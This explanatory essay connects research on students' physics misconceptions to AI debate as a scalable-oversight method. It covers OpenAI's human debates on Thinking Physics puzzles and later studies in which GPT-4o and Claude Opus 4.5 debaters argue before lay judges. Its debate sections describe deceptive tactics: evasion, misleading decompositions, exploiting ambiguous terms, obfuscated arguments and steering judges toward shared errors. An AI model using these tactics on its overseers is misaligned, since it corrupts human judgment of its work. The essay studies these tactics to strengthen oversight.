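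According to Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, interactive teaching triples students' gains on conceptual tests. That is true at Harvard between 1990 and 1997, but peer instruction only doubled the gain in its first year. By 1997 the department had also introduced a textbook that deals directly with common difficulties in mechanics, and group work in the weekly discussion sections, so peer instruction can't account for all of that year's gain of 0.74. Five instructors taught the calculus course over these years, which makes it less likely that one gifted teacher produced the results. *Peer Instruction* (Fagen, Crouch and Mazur, 2002), a survey of people who use the method, found that other institutions also had gains above the usual level for lectures.

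Harvard's students raised their FCI scores through a different kind of practice, not by solving more standard problems. Lecturers spent less time on calculation than before, and students learned it mainly from homework and discussion sections. Their calculation skills did not appear to suffer. In 1991, Mazur's class took the 1985 final exam, which consisted entirely of calculations, and averaged 69 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in 1985.

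Crouch and Mazur also recorded how answers changed during the discussions. In the autumn of 1997, students reached nearly half of their correct answers only after talking to their neighbours, and went from a right answer to a wrong one 6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for debate, where a judge also hears people argue for different answers. But the neighbours were arguing for what they believed, and the lecturers tried to choose questions that 35 to 70 per cent of the class would get right alone. Crouch and Mazur warn that below 35 per cent, too few students may understand the ideas for a discussion to be fruitful without more guidance. Many of the classic impetus questions would fall below 35 per cent with an untrained audience.

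### Fifteen hundred textbook problems

The strongest evidence that more practice does not remove the errors comes from South Korea. In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, Kim and Pak (2002) compared how many textbook problems students had solved with how well they understood basic mechanics. The students estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 problems each, with an average of about 1,500. They had little trouble with formulas and mathematics but still had many of the well-known conceptual difficulties, and there was little correlation between the number of problems they had solved and their understanding of the concepts.

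This can happen with the tossed coin, for example. A typical textbook problem gives the coin's initial speed, 3 metres per second, and the student has to work out how high it rises. The student picks the formula h = v² / 2g, where g is now the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and gets 9 / 19.6 metres, or 46 centimetres. The student doesn't have to say which forces act on the coin, so one who thinks the force of the throw is still pushing it upwards gets the same answer and full marks, and can solve a thousand more such problems without discovering the mistake.

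When students do face a conceptual question, they may not connect it with the physics they know. *A Framework for Understanding the Impact of Integrating Conceptual and Quantitative Reasoning* (2025), a paper on teaching quantum optics, reviews the Korean study and reports that the students often relied on gut feeling instead of applying a physical principle. But the same paper describes an experiment in which students did better on conceptual problems after solving calculations based on the same physics, and many noticed the similarity and used it. For the coin, such a calculation might ask for the net force halfway up. The acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared downwards and the mass is 0.005 kilograms, so the net force is 0.049 newtons downwards. This equals the coin's weight, so there is no remaining upward force from the throw.

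The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the errors themselves. Few people can say accurately how many physics problems they have solved in their lives, and such mistakes make a real relationship look smaller. In standard test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error. If the true correlation were 0.5, the reliability of the students' estimates 0.5 and that of the concept test 0.8, Kim and Pak would have seen a correlation of only about 0.32. Students who find physics hard may also do more problems to catch up, which would hide some of the benefit.

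The study also included only people who had solved at least 300 problems. If the first 200 teach a student a good deal and the next 2,000 very little, the comparison will miss most of the effect of practice. But these limitations don't account for the main result, that people who had solved about 1,500 problems on average still made many of the familiar mistakes.

Some mistakes may be easier to get rid of than others. *Students' Stability on the Misconceptions of Newton's Laws by Grades* (2000), another Korean study, compared the wrong answers that pupils chose in different school years. Pupils easily overcame some misconceptions, mostly those about simple or visual ideas. Others stayed about as common, and some grew stronger. A total score would combine all three kinds of misconception.

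### Five years of school physics in China

First-year students in China score better on the FCI than Americans, which suggests that years of conventional schooling do affect these beliefs. In *Learning of Content Knowledge and Development of Scientific Reasoning Ability*, Bao, Fang and colleagues (2008) tested first-year science and engineering students at one American and two Chinese universities before they had studied the material at university. Different groups of students took the FCI, a test of electricity and magnetism, and Lawson's Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning, which covers general skills such as working with proportions and probabilities, or seeing that a fair experiment changes one thing at a time. The table gives their average scores in per cent, with the number of students in brackets.

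| Test | American university | First Chinese university | Second Chinese university |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | 49.5 (1,950) | 85.0 (212) | 88.7 (122) |
| Electricity and magnetism | 31.3 (235) | 64.2 (211) | 68.1 (120) |
| Scientific reasoning | 76.3 (646) | 74.6 (206) | – |

The average Chinese student thus entered university with at least the 85 per cent score that Hestenes and Halloun required of a confirmed Newtonian. American students rarely reach that score even after an interactive course. When Bao's group extended the comparison to four American and three Chinese universities, the American students averaged 49 per cent on the FCI and the Chinese students 86 per cent, almost the same as before.

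Every student in the Chinese school system takes physics from grade 8 to grade 12 under a national standard. Students study the topics on the FCI in grade 8 and again, at a higher level, in grade 10. The courses use algebra but no calculus, and according to Bao and colleagues they strongly emphasize both correct concepts and hard problems. In the United States, only about one in three high-school students took a two-semester physics course at the time. Some of the American students in the study had taken advanced physics at school and others had taken none, and their scores varied widely.

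The two countries' averages on Lawson's test were nearly equal, so the Chinese students did not simply reason better in general. Bao's group also gave the test to pupils in the last two years of school, and the averages were again close, at 64 per cent in the United States and 63 in China. These pupils found the test harder, so the similar averages among science students were probably not just a result of the test being too easy. Individual students' scores on the FCI and Lawson's test were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 in a Chinese class and 0.20 in an American one. Apparently one can learn a lot of mechanics without getting better at reasoning about other things, so a judge who knows the right answer about the coin may not be good at weighing arguments on an unfamiliar subject.

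Selection is a more serious alternative explanation. Chinese students compete for university places in a national exam, so the ones Bao tested had already done well in school subjects. But selection would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap. If the American scores followed a bell curve, only about the top 8 per cent of those students, all of them already in science and engineering, would average 85. In the larger comparison, students at a Chinese university ranked among the top 130 also scored about as well as students at one in the top 30, which is hard to explain if the scores mainly reflect a university's selectivity. School teaching probably accounts for much of the difference, although Bao and colleagues did not test the same students before and after those five years.

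### How both results can hold

Kim and Pak found little benefit from practice, while Bao and colleagues found what looks like a very large one, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kim and Pak studied students who had all solved hundreds of problems, and asked whether those who had solved more understood more. Bao and colleagues compared students who had taken five years of physics with students who had mostly taken far less. Both results are what one would expect if understanding rises quickly at first and then levels off.

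The tests also set different standards. A student who scores 85 per cent on the FCI still misses four or five of the 30 questions and may have chosen some of the right answers for bad reasons, so a researcher looking for remaining conceptual difficulties could easily find several. The Chinese average also does not show how many students still held the impetus belief.

Sample size matters more for the Korean result, because it takes many students to measure a correlation well. If the scores of 30 students show no correlation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.36 and +0.36. With 300 students, that range shrinks to about ±0.11. The Chinese lead of more than 35 percentage points is far too large to come from chance differences in who took the test.

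The students may also have practised differently. Kim and Pak counted textbook problems, whereas the Chinese curriculum returned to the same ideas two years later and, according to Bao, taught concepts deliberately. This would fit the Harvard results, where the kind of practice mattered a lot. But it is only a plausible guess, because Bao and colleagues did not record how many problems the Chinese students had solved or observe their lessons. Many of those lessons presumably included standard problems too.

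The impetus belief often survives one ordinary lecture course, and sometimes a great many textbook problems after that. But people can be taught out of such beliefs. Harvard's students averaged 92 per cent on the FCI in 1997, after about two months of instruction, and most of the Chinese students probably never had a course designed around physicists' research on misconceptions.

Skill with formulas, on the other hand, is poor evidence that someone's intuition is right. The two are somewhat correlated, both among the students at Arizona State and across the courses in Hake's survey. But Hake compared whole classes, and a good course can raise a class's average on both kinds of test even if many individual students do well on only one. Someone who can calculate in a few seconds that the coin rises 46 centimetres may still think the force of the throw carries it there.

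## Human debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI

In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI held debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions. This seems to be the only time anyone has tried debate on problems of this kind. The team included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Christiano and Irving had helped propose debate in 2018. Many of the early debates failed, and the team mostly attributed this to what dishonest debaters could get away with rather than to the judges' beliefs about physics.

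People played every role because AI systems could not yet argue well enough in ordinary language. Irving and Amanda Askell had proposed such debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, with two experts debating a question in their own field, one of them lying, and a layperson judging. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains why such a judge needs help. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Training an AI system on lay ratings would reward such answers too.

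### Experts, judges and *Thinking Physics*

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein on subjects from mechanics to relativity. The puzzles require a careful grasp of the concepts but little calculation. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues later recorded 84 per cent accuracy among judges of debates about short stories.

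Such a high target can be tested with few debates. If judges are right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that they get six or fewer out of ten debates right is only about 1 in 80. Ten debates are therefore enough to expose a set of rules that falls well short, whereas it could take hundreds to show that one set is slightly better than another.

Good questions were hard to find. Attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to understand them well enough to answer reliably. Each question also needed a single right answer and no simple argument that would settle it. A question about slinkies failed because none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for the springs' behavior, even though videos show it clearly.

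Good judges were hard to find too. The first ones came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they tended to rush. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test that the team introduced later. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one question wrong on a physics quiz much easier than the debates. This excluded careless readers as well as people who might already know the answers.

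### An ice cube with a bubble in it

One of the questions is about an ice cube that has a large air bubble inside and floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

Suppose the cube has a volume of 100 cubic centimetres, of which 20 are air and 80 are ice. Ice has a mass of 0.917 grams per cubic centimetre, so the cube has a mass of 73.4 grams, ignoring the air. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes an object up with a force equal to the weight of the water the object displaces. The cube floats, so this force equals the cube's weight, and the cube displaces 73.4 grams of water. A gram of water takes up one cubic centimetre, so 73.4 cubic centimetres of the cube are below the surface and 26.6 are above it.

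The ice melts into 73.4 grams of water, which exactly fills the 73.4 cubic centimetres that the cube occupied below the surface, so the level stays the same. The bubble only makes the cube float higher. Oberlin College's *Melting ice* gives the same argument for ordinary ice.

People wrongly predict both a rise and a fall in the water level. In a PBS video about a similar riddle, one speaker reasons that melting adds the ice above the surface to the water in the glass, so the level should rise. The speaker overlooks that ice shrinks when it melts. A student who posted on Physics Forums as starstruck_ had the right intuition about plain ice, but a partner talked them out of it by arguing that water expands when it freezes, so the level must drop when the ice melts. The partner was right about the shrinking but forgot that part of the ice had been above the water. In the example with the bubble,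 the cube loses 20 cubic centimetres of air and 6.6 from the melting itself, and the total of 26.6 is exactly the volume that was above the water.

In Epstein's version, three icebergs float in three full baths. One contains air, one unfrozen water and one a railway spike. When the ice melts, the level stays the same in the first two baths and falls in the third. A 10-cubic-centimetre spike has a mass of about 79 grams, so it displaces about 79 cubic centimetres of water while the ice carries it, but only 10 once it lies on the bottom. A judge who half understands this case could easily conclude that the air bubble must change the level too.

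A reader called neorich, also on Physics Forums, accepted the book's answers for the water and the spike but objected to the one for the air, arguing that air has weight, so the bubble should push the iceberg slightly deeper and the level should fall when the air escapes. The bubble in the example has a mass of about 0.024 grams, which would make the difference 0.024 cubic centimetres, less than a drop. This figure leaves out the surrounding air, which also pushes the cube up a little. That push cancels the weight of the bubble and leaves a rise of about 0.008 cubic centimetres. The book's answer is correct for any practical purpose, but a dishonest debater could use the objection to confuse a judge for a long time.

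Mistakes about floating are common even among people who have studied it. Loverude, Kautz and Heron found that after standard teaching, many science and engineering students still couldn't predict whether simple objects would float or sink. But these mistakes vary more than those about the tossed coin. Wagner and Shaffer (2017) list over 150 misconceptions about buoyancy, drawn from earlier studies and from undergraduates' answers. Ten lay judges might therefore start with several wrong ideas about the ice cube, or with none, rather than sharing one.

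### How dishonest debaters escaped

At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters in any form they liked. These debates were unreliable, so the team tried better judges who could question the debaters. Even very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

The honest debater had to find the flaw in the other side's argument and keep the judge's attention on it. Dishonest debaters often evaded this by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then added a new question. With so many points unresolved, judges struggled to track which objections a debater had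 answered.

Barnes did not think that closer reading would have solved this. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, she described two physicists who each say there is a flaw in the other's argument. A listener who doesn't understand the subject won't know which flaw to look into, even if they comprehend perfectly what both physicists say.

A dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making only true statements. With the ice cube, the debater might say that the air escapes, that the ice shrinks, and that a smaller object takes up less room. Each statement is true, but together they direct attention to the size of the whole cube, when only the part below the surface matters. An honest debater who attacks the statements one by one will not find a false one. Barnes and colleagues noticed that the honest side did worse when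 it spent the debate attacking such an argument than when it presented its own explanation and left the dishonest side to attack. They therefore changed the rules so that both debaters wrote at the same time, and each had to make their own argument and criticise the other's.

### Narrowing the dispute

The team also divided the debate into rounds. In each round, a debater supports their position with two to four short claims and then objects to the opponent's claims. The opponent can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, so the dispute gets narrower each time. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge assumes that one debater is completely honest, so catching the other in a single lie is enough to decide the debate.

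Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but a dishonest debater claims there are nine. In the next round, the debater has to claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). A round later, the debater claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10, which leaves the judge only a handful of numbers to check.

But the word "between" is ambiguous, so the dishonest debater can choose whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under attack. If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach a total of five. If it excludes 5, the claim is false, because the only prime between 5 and 10 is 7.

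The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" caused the same problem in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Suppose the bubble in the example lies wholly under water and the air leaks out before any ice melts, so water fills the hole. Before the leak, the cube displaced 73.4 cubic centimetres of water, 53.4 with ice and 20 with air. Afterwards, the ice alone has to displace all 73.4. The ice's displacement has risen by 20 cubic centimetres, but the total hasn't changed, so nothing spills.

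A dishonest debater could use "displacement" to mean the ice's displacement when asked whether it increases, then the total displacement when asked why water spills. The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. They expected the problem to be worse with less familiar concepts.

Their remedy was cross-examination. If the debaters are AI systems, an experimenter can save a copy of each one when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it answers that "displacement" means the ice alone, the honest debater can point out that the spill does not follow, and if it answers that the word covers ice and air together, the honest debater can show that the total has not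 increased. The honest debater can also ask the copy several times and show the judge any contradiction.

The team could not copy a person in the middle of a debate, so it needed other ways to resolve ambiguities. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could return to the earlier round, settle what the statement had meant and replay the debate from there. The team also considered bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate. If the original puzzle was ambiguous, debaters could ask a third person who knew no more physics than the judge and did not know the answer.

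Another rule, Barnes told Filan, let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose the subject of the next round, because debaters often know where the error is and the judge can only guess. An honest debater who leads the judge to a real error wins the points back, but a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no error keeps losing points.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, though they did not publish a comparison of verdicts with and without it. They also had a theoretical reason to like it. In a mathematical model where debaters have unlimited computing power, ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger.

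To test the new rules, the team looked for outsiders who were good at physics and deception. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked such people to play the dishonest role against trained honest debaters. The questions were mostly harder ones from the early chapters of *Thinking Physics*, with some probability puzzles. Judges would have five minutes to assess the final round.

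### Flaws that neither debater can find

All these rules rely on the honest debater knowing where the dishonest argument goes wrong. When Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes, she was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong but could not say which step contained the error.

Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of a long argument is false, but neither knows which step contains the flaw. Almost every step the judge might check is correct. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the two cases look alike to the judge.

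Narrowing the dispute does not help if the honest debater has to guess where to look. Suppose one step of a 1,024-step argument is wrong, and each round halves the part in dispute, so that one step remains after ten rounds. A debater who knows where the flaw is will always reach it, but one who guesses will reach it on average once in 1,024 debates. The theoretical results avoid this problem only because they assume that the debaters can find any flaw, however much computation that takes. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters have the computing power to check.

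The team thought the problem could arise for every physics question they had studied, including ones about a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes was more cautious in her interview with Filan, and said they had not robustly shown this by experiment. She thought she might recognise an unnecessarily complicated argument in mechanics, because she knew that energy arguments are usually simpler, but that she would have no such instinct in quantum physics. A lay judge might lack that instinct in mechanics too.

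Honest explanations can also be long, because an expert takes for granted many steps that a layperson needs to see. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments in full and reached about 30 statements in each before they were halfway through. At some points, the honest debater was almost certain of a statement and the dishonest one put its probability at 96 per cent. A judge would often have to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. The honest side could lose because a judge slightly doubted a true statement, and people have stronger doubts than that about true statements that contradict their intuition.

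### What the judges believed beforehand

The team's first plan would have revealed something about those intuitions. It included two baselines: how often judges were right before reading anything, and how often they were right after reading a single correct or incorrect explanation. The first is like the pretest in a physics course. But the team moved away from this plan when the debates kept failing with good judges, partly because it could test new rules faster by aiming for 90 per cent.

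That made sense for a team trying to improve the rules, but it makes the results hard to use for studying intuition. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges choose the right answer after a debate. If only 30 would have chosen it beforehand, the debate helped a lot. If 60 would have chosen it beforehand, the debate may have had no effect, or it may have corrected 20 judges and misled 20 others. In all three cases, the result is 30 percentage points short of the 90 per cent target.

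The screening test doesn't show whether judges held a mistaken intuition about the subject of the debate. A wrong answer to an easy physics question may be only a guess, and the question may not concern that subject. Barnes told Filan that people get "very confused" about the icebergs. That differs from Cooke and Breedin's experiments, in which people confidently chose wrong paths for moving objects.

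Evasion, ambiguity and hidden flaws could mislead even a judge who had no opinion about floating ice. Wrong intuitions probably mattered more when a dishonest debater imposed a misleading framework. A judge who already pictures the melting cube as shrinking will readily accept a discussion of its total size, and may see the honest debater's talk of displaced water as a distraction. But Barnes and colleagues do not report whether such arguments worked better on judges who started with the matching wrong answer.

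An earlier debate about theoretical computer science shows more directly how a judge's own ideas can decide the outcome. Irving and Askell report that the lay judge chose the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected it but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. The mistake was about what the question meant, not about its answer, but a debater could miss a misconception about physics in the same way.

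Irving and Askell had also suggested, only as an intuition, that debate might help good judges reason better but leave judges below some level of ability more firmly wrong. They proposed that some experiments deliberately use questions that trigger known biases. The physics debates came close to this because judges often got the questions wrong, but without the judges' first answers, nobody can tell whether debate weakened or reinforced their mistakes.

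Later researchers have mostly chosen other subjects. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions about texts that the judges could not see, as Michael and colleagues had done. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) took account of judges' prior beliefs, but those beliefs were about COVID-19. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws some of its questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Most laypeople would have no intuition, right or wrong, about a graduate-level physics problem, so judging a debate about one would be more like judging a debate about a story they had not read than one about a puck sliding across the ice.

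## Debates before judges who start with the wrong belief

The OpenAI team did not record what its judges believed before each debate. Two later experiments did, so they give some idea of whether debate corrects people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know much about. In both experiments, people judged debates between AI systems and were more accurate after a debate than before it.

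### Sceptics and COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge read a claim, decided whether it was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them before answering again. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

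The researchers gave the models both reliable sources and misinformation, so the side arguing for the wrong answer had something to quote. The judges could not look at the sources themselves. There were 448 usable sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
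|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and this difference was not statistically significant. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's views was not significant either, so it is unclear whether it did.

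We can learn little from the sceptics' results about strongly held wrong beliefs, because the sceptics were right 62 per cent of the time before hearing any debate, almost as often as everyone else. Their general outlook did not commit them to wrong answers on these claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone who distrusts all masks could easily accept that, while someone who trusts them might wrongly reject it. Another was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and it is hard to see which answer a sceptic would favour. By contrast, most of the Cleveland students drew the bomb's path wrongly before their lectures.

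The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Going by their first answers, these 51 knew hardly more about the claims than the full group had, but they had more practice and were probably better at weighing arguments. That could account for some of debate's lead, and less careful judges might gain less than seven points from a debate.

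### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

The published figures imply that mainstream judges went from a wrong answer to a right one about as often in debate as in consultancy, in roughly 15.5 per cent of sessions. But they gave up a right answer in only 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 per cent of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one, with no opponent to expose the weak points. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges in the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues went wrong because a human consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Rahman's sceptics kept their right answers against a wrong consultant 61 per cent of the time, compared with 39.5 per cent for mainstream judges. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also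 slower to trust an AI adviser.

Judges who began with the wrong answer did best when they heard only from an honest consultant, changing to the right answer in 75 per cent of 83 sessions. Debates did worse than this at every level of initial confidence, presumably because the judge also heard a case for the wrong answer. But a judge who needs help usually can't tell whether a lone adviser is honest. The table shows what happened to wrong and right first answers, in per cent, by the judge's initial confidence.

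| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers lost, debate | Right answers lost, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5 | 53.6 | 11.8 | 40.7 |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0 | 46.5 | 20.2 | 35.6 |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3 | 41.9 | 13.1 | 26.7 |

At all three confidence levels, judges abandoned significantly fewer right answers in debates than in consultancies. The two formats did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers, though the most confident judges corrected slightly more in consultancies. Judges kept two thirds of their confidently wrong answers after a debate. That figure is the study's closest match to the case of a judge who is sure that a rising coin still has the force of the throw in it.

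Debate did give judges a more realistic idea of how far to trust their own verdicts. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the judge's confidence in answer i as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Someone who is 90 per cent confident and wrong adds 0.81 to the sum, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores exactly 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so these judges would have scored better by calling every answer a coin toss.

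### Supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules

Carro and colleagues started with ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, planets around other stars and "mirror" versions of biological molecules. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two narrower statements on the same topic. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had supported research into such flights but later concluded they were not viable.

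Anyone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false statement more plausible. The general belief influenced people's answers to the narrower questions, because the two matched about 67 per cent of the time across the human experiments. In the main debate experiment, judges with the wrong general belief got only 20 per cent of the narrower questions right before the debate. They were wrong much more often than Rahman's sceptics, so debate had far more errors to correct.

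The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. They did not know what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice. The project had 507 participants, but the main comparison is between 92 people who read debates and 80 who questioned a consultant.

| Method and general belief | Judges | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
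|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 16 | 18 |

The overall improvement after debate was statistically significant. Random changes of mind are unlikely to explain it, because 35 per cent of the judges who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with only 11 per cent of those who had been right. In consultancy, the numbers of people switching to and from the right answer were almost equal.

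Only 53 of the 92 judges (57.6 per cent) were right at the end, and 92 coin tosses would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The debates moved judges in the right direction, but this score is not good evidence that they made the judges reliable. Debate's lead over consultancy is also uncertain. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance in groups of this size, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower.

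Judges with the wrong general belief gained 24 points, compared with 8.5 for the others. There were only 45 of them, and the larger gain was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. These judges were also still wrong more often than right. They gained more mainly because more of them had started with a wrong answer. Of the 36 who had initially chosen the wrong narrower statement, 13 switched, or 36 per cent. Among judges with the right general belief, 6 of the 18 who had chosen the wrong statement switched, or 33 per cent. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that judges with the wrong general belief were less likely to give up a wrong answer after the debate.

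Judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debates. It rose more after consultancies, from 57 to 73, although those judges became no more accurate. As in Rahman's experiment, debate seemed to help people more if they had been unsure at first, but the difference was only about four points and was not significant.

Judges' confidence after a debate was a better guide to whether their verdicts were right. In a larger sample that included other experiments, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75. Someone supervising an AI system could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts and ask for more debates. However, raising the threshold to 85 left only 28 per cent of verdicts and hardly improved accuracy. Filtering might also fail in mechanics, since the untrained people in Cooke and Breedin's experiment were no less confident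 on the task they did worse at.

### A different question after the debate

In a separate experiment, 89 participants answered a new question on the same general topic after the debate. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flights, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight. Someone who has only picked up an answer about the ban may get this wrong, but someone who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier.

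Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent on new questions afterwards. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate appears to carry over to related questions, but the final score was not significantly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also note that this score was almost the same as in the main debate experiment. That is weak support, because the difference between the two scores could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The new questions may also have been easier than the earlier ones.

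A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate without learning anything that transfers. But if the same people judge many debates on related subjects, it matters whether they start each debate with the old misconception.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also calculated what would happen if three judges voted. They took 216 people from three completed experiments and sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1 per cent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy was 45.8 per cent before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it, the highest final figure for any of the human experiments.

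Most of this rise of nearly 20 points comes from the debate itself. In a similar set of data, single judges were right about 61 per cent of the time after debates, so voting added only one to four points. With weighted voting, 47 groups were right, compared with 45 under a simple majority.

The result also depended heavily on what the voters believed at the start. In half of the groups, most members had the right general belief, and weighted voting was right 86 per cent of the time after the debate. In the other half, most members had the wrong belief, and weighted voting was right 19 per cent of the time before the debate and 44 per cent after it, which is still worse than a coin toss. The overall figure of 65.3 per cent averages these two results, so it reflects the researchers' choice to balance the groups. If most people in a population shared the misconception, most juries drawn from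 it would have a mistaken majority.

Discussion among judges did not help either. In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 52 per cent before the debate, 63 per cent after it (not a significant rise after correction) and 62 per cent after the discussion, but their confidence still went up. Harvard students did learn a lot from arguing with their neighbours, but they had not first read the best arguments for both sides, and their lecturers tried to pick questions that a good share of the class could already answer.

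Carro and colleagues got weaker results with AI judges. Debate had no significant effect on accuracy in most cases, though it made a few language models more accurate and a few less accurate.

### Errors that judges share

Systematic human error is a recognised weak point of debate, according to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a typical design, the argument branches into smaller and smaller questions, and a person answers some of them at the end. Occasional random mistakes are a minor problem, but if people reliably get one kind of question wrong, a dishonest debater has a reason to steer every argument towards it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, whose work Carro and colleagues cite, argue that debaters could win this way and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk.

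*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* assumes that the person checking an AI system's answer may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees therefore depend on two rates in each round: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Suppose one fifth of checks wrongly pass a false step. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that three checks all pass the step is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If the mistakes come from a misconception, a judge who gets the first check wrong will probably get the other two wrong as well, so repeating the check achieves very little.

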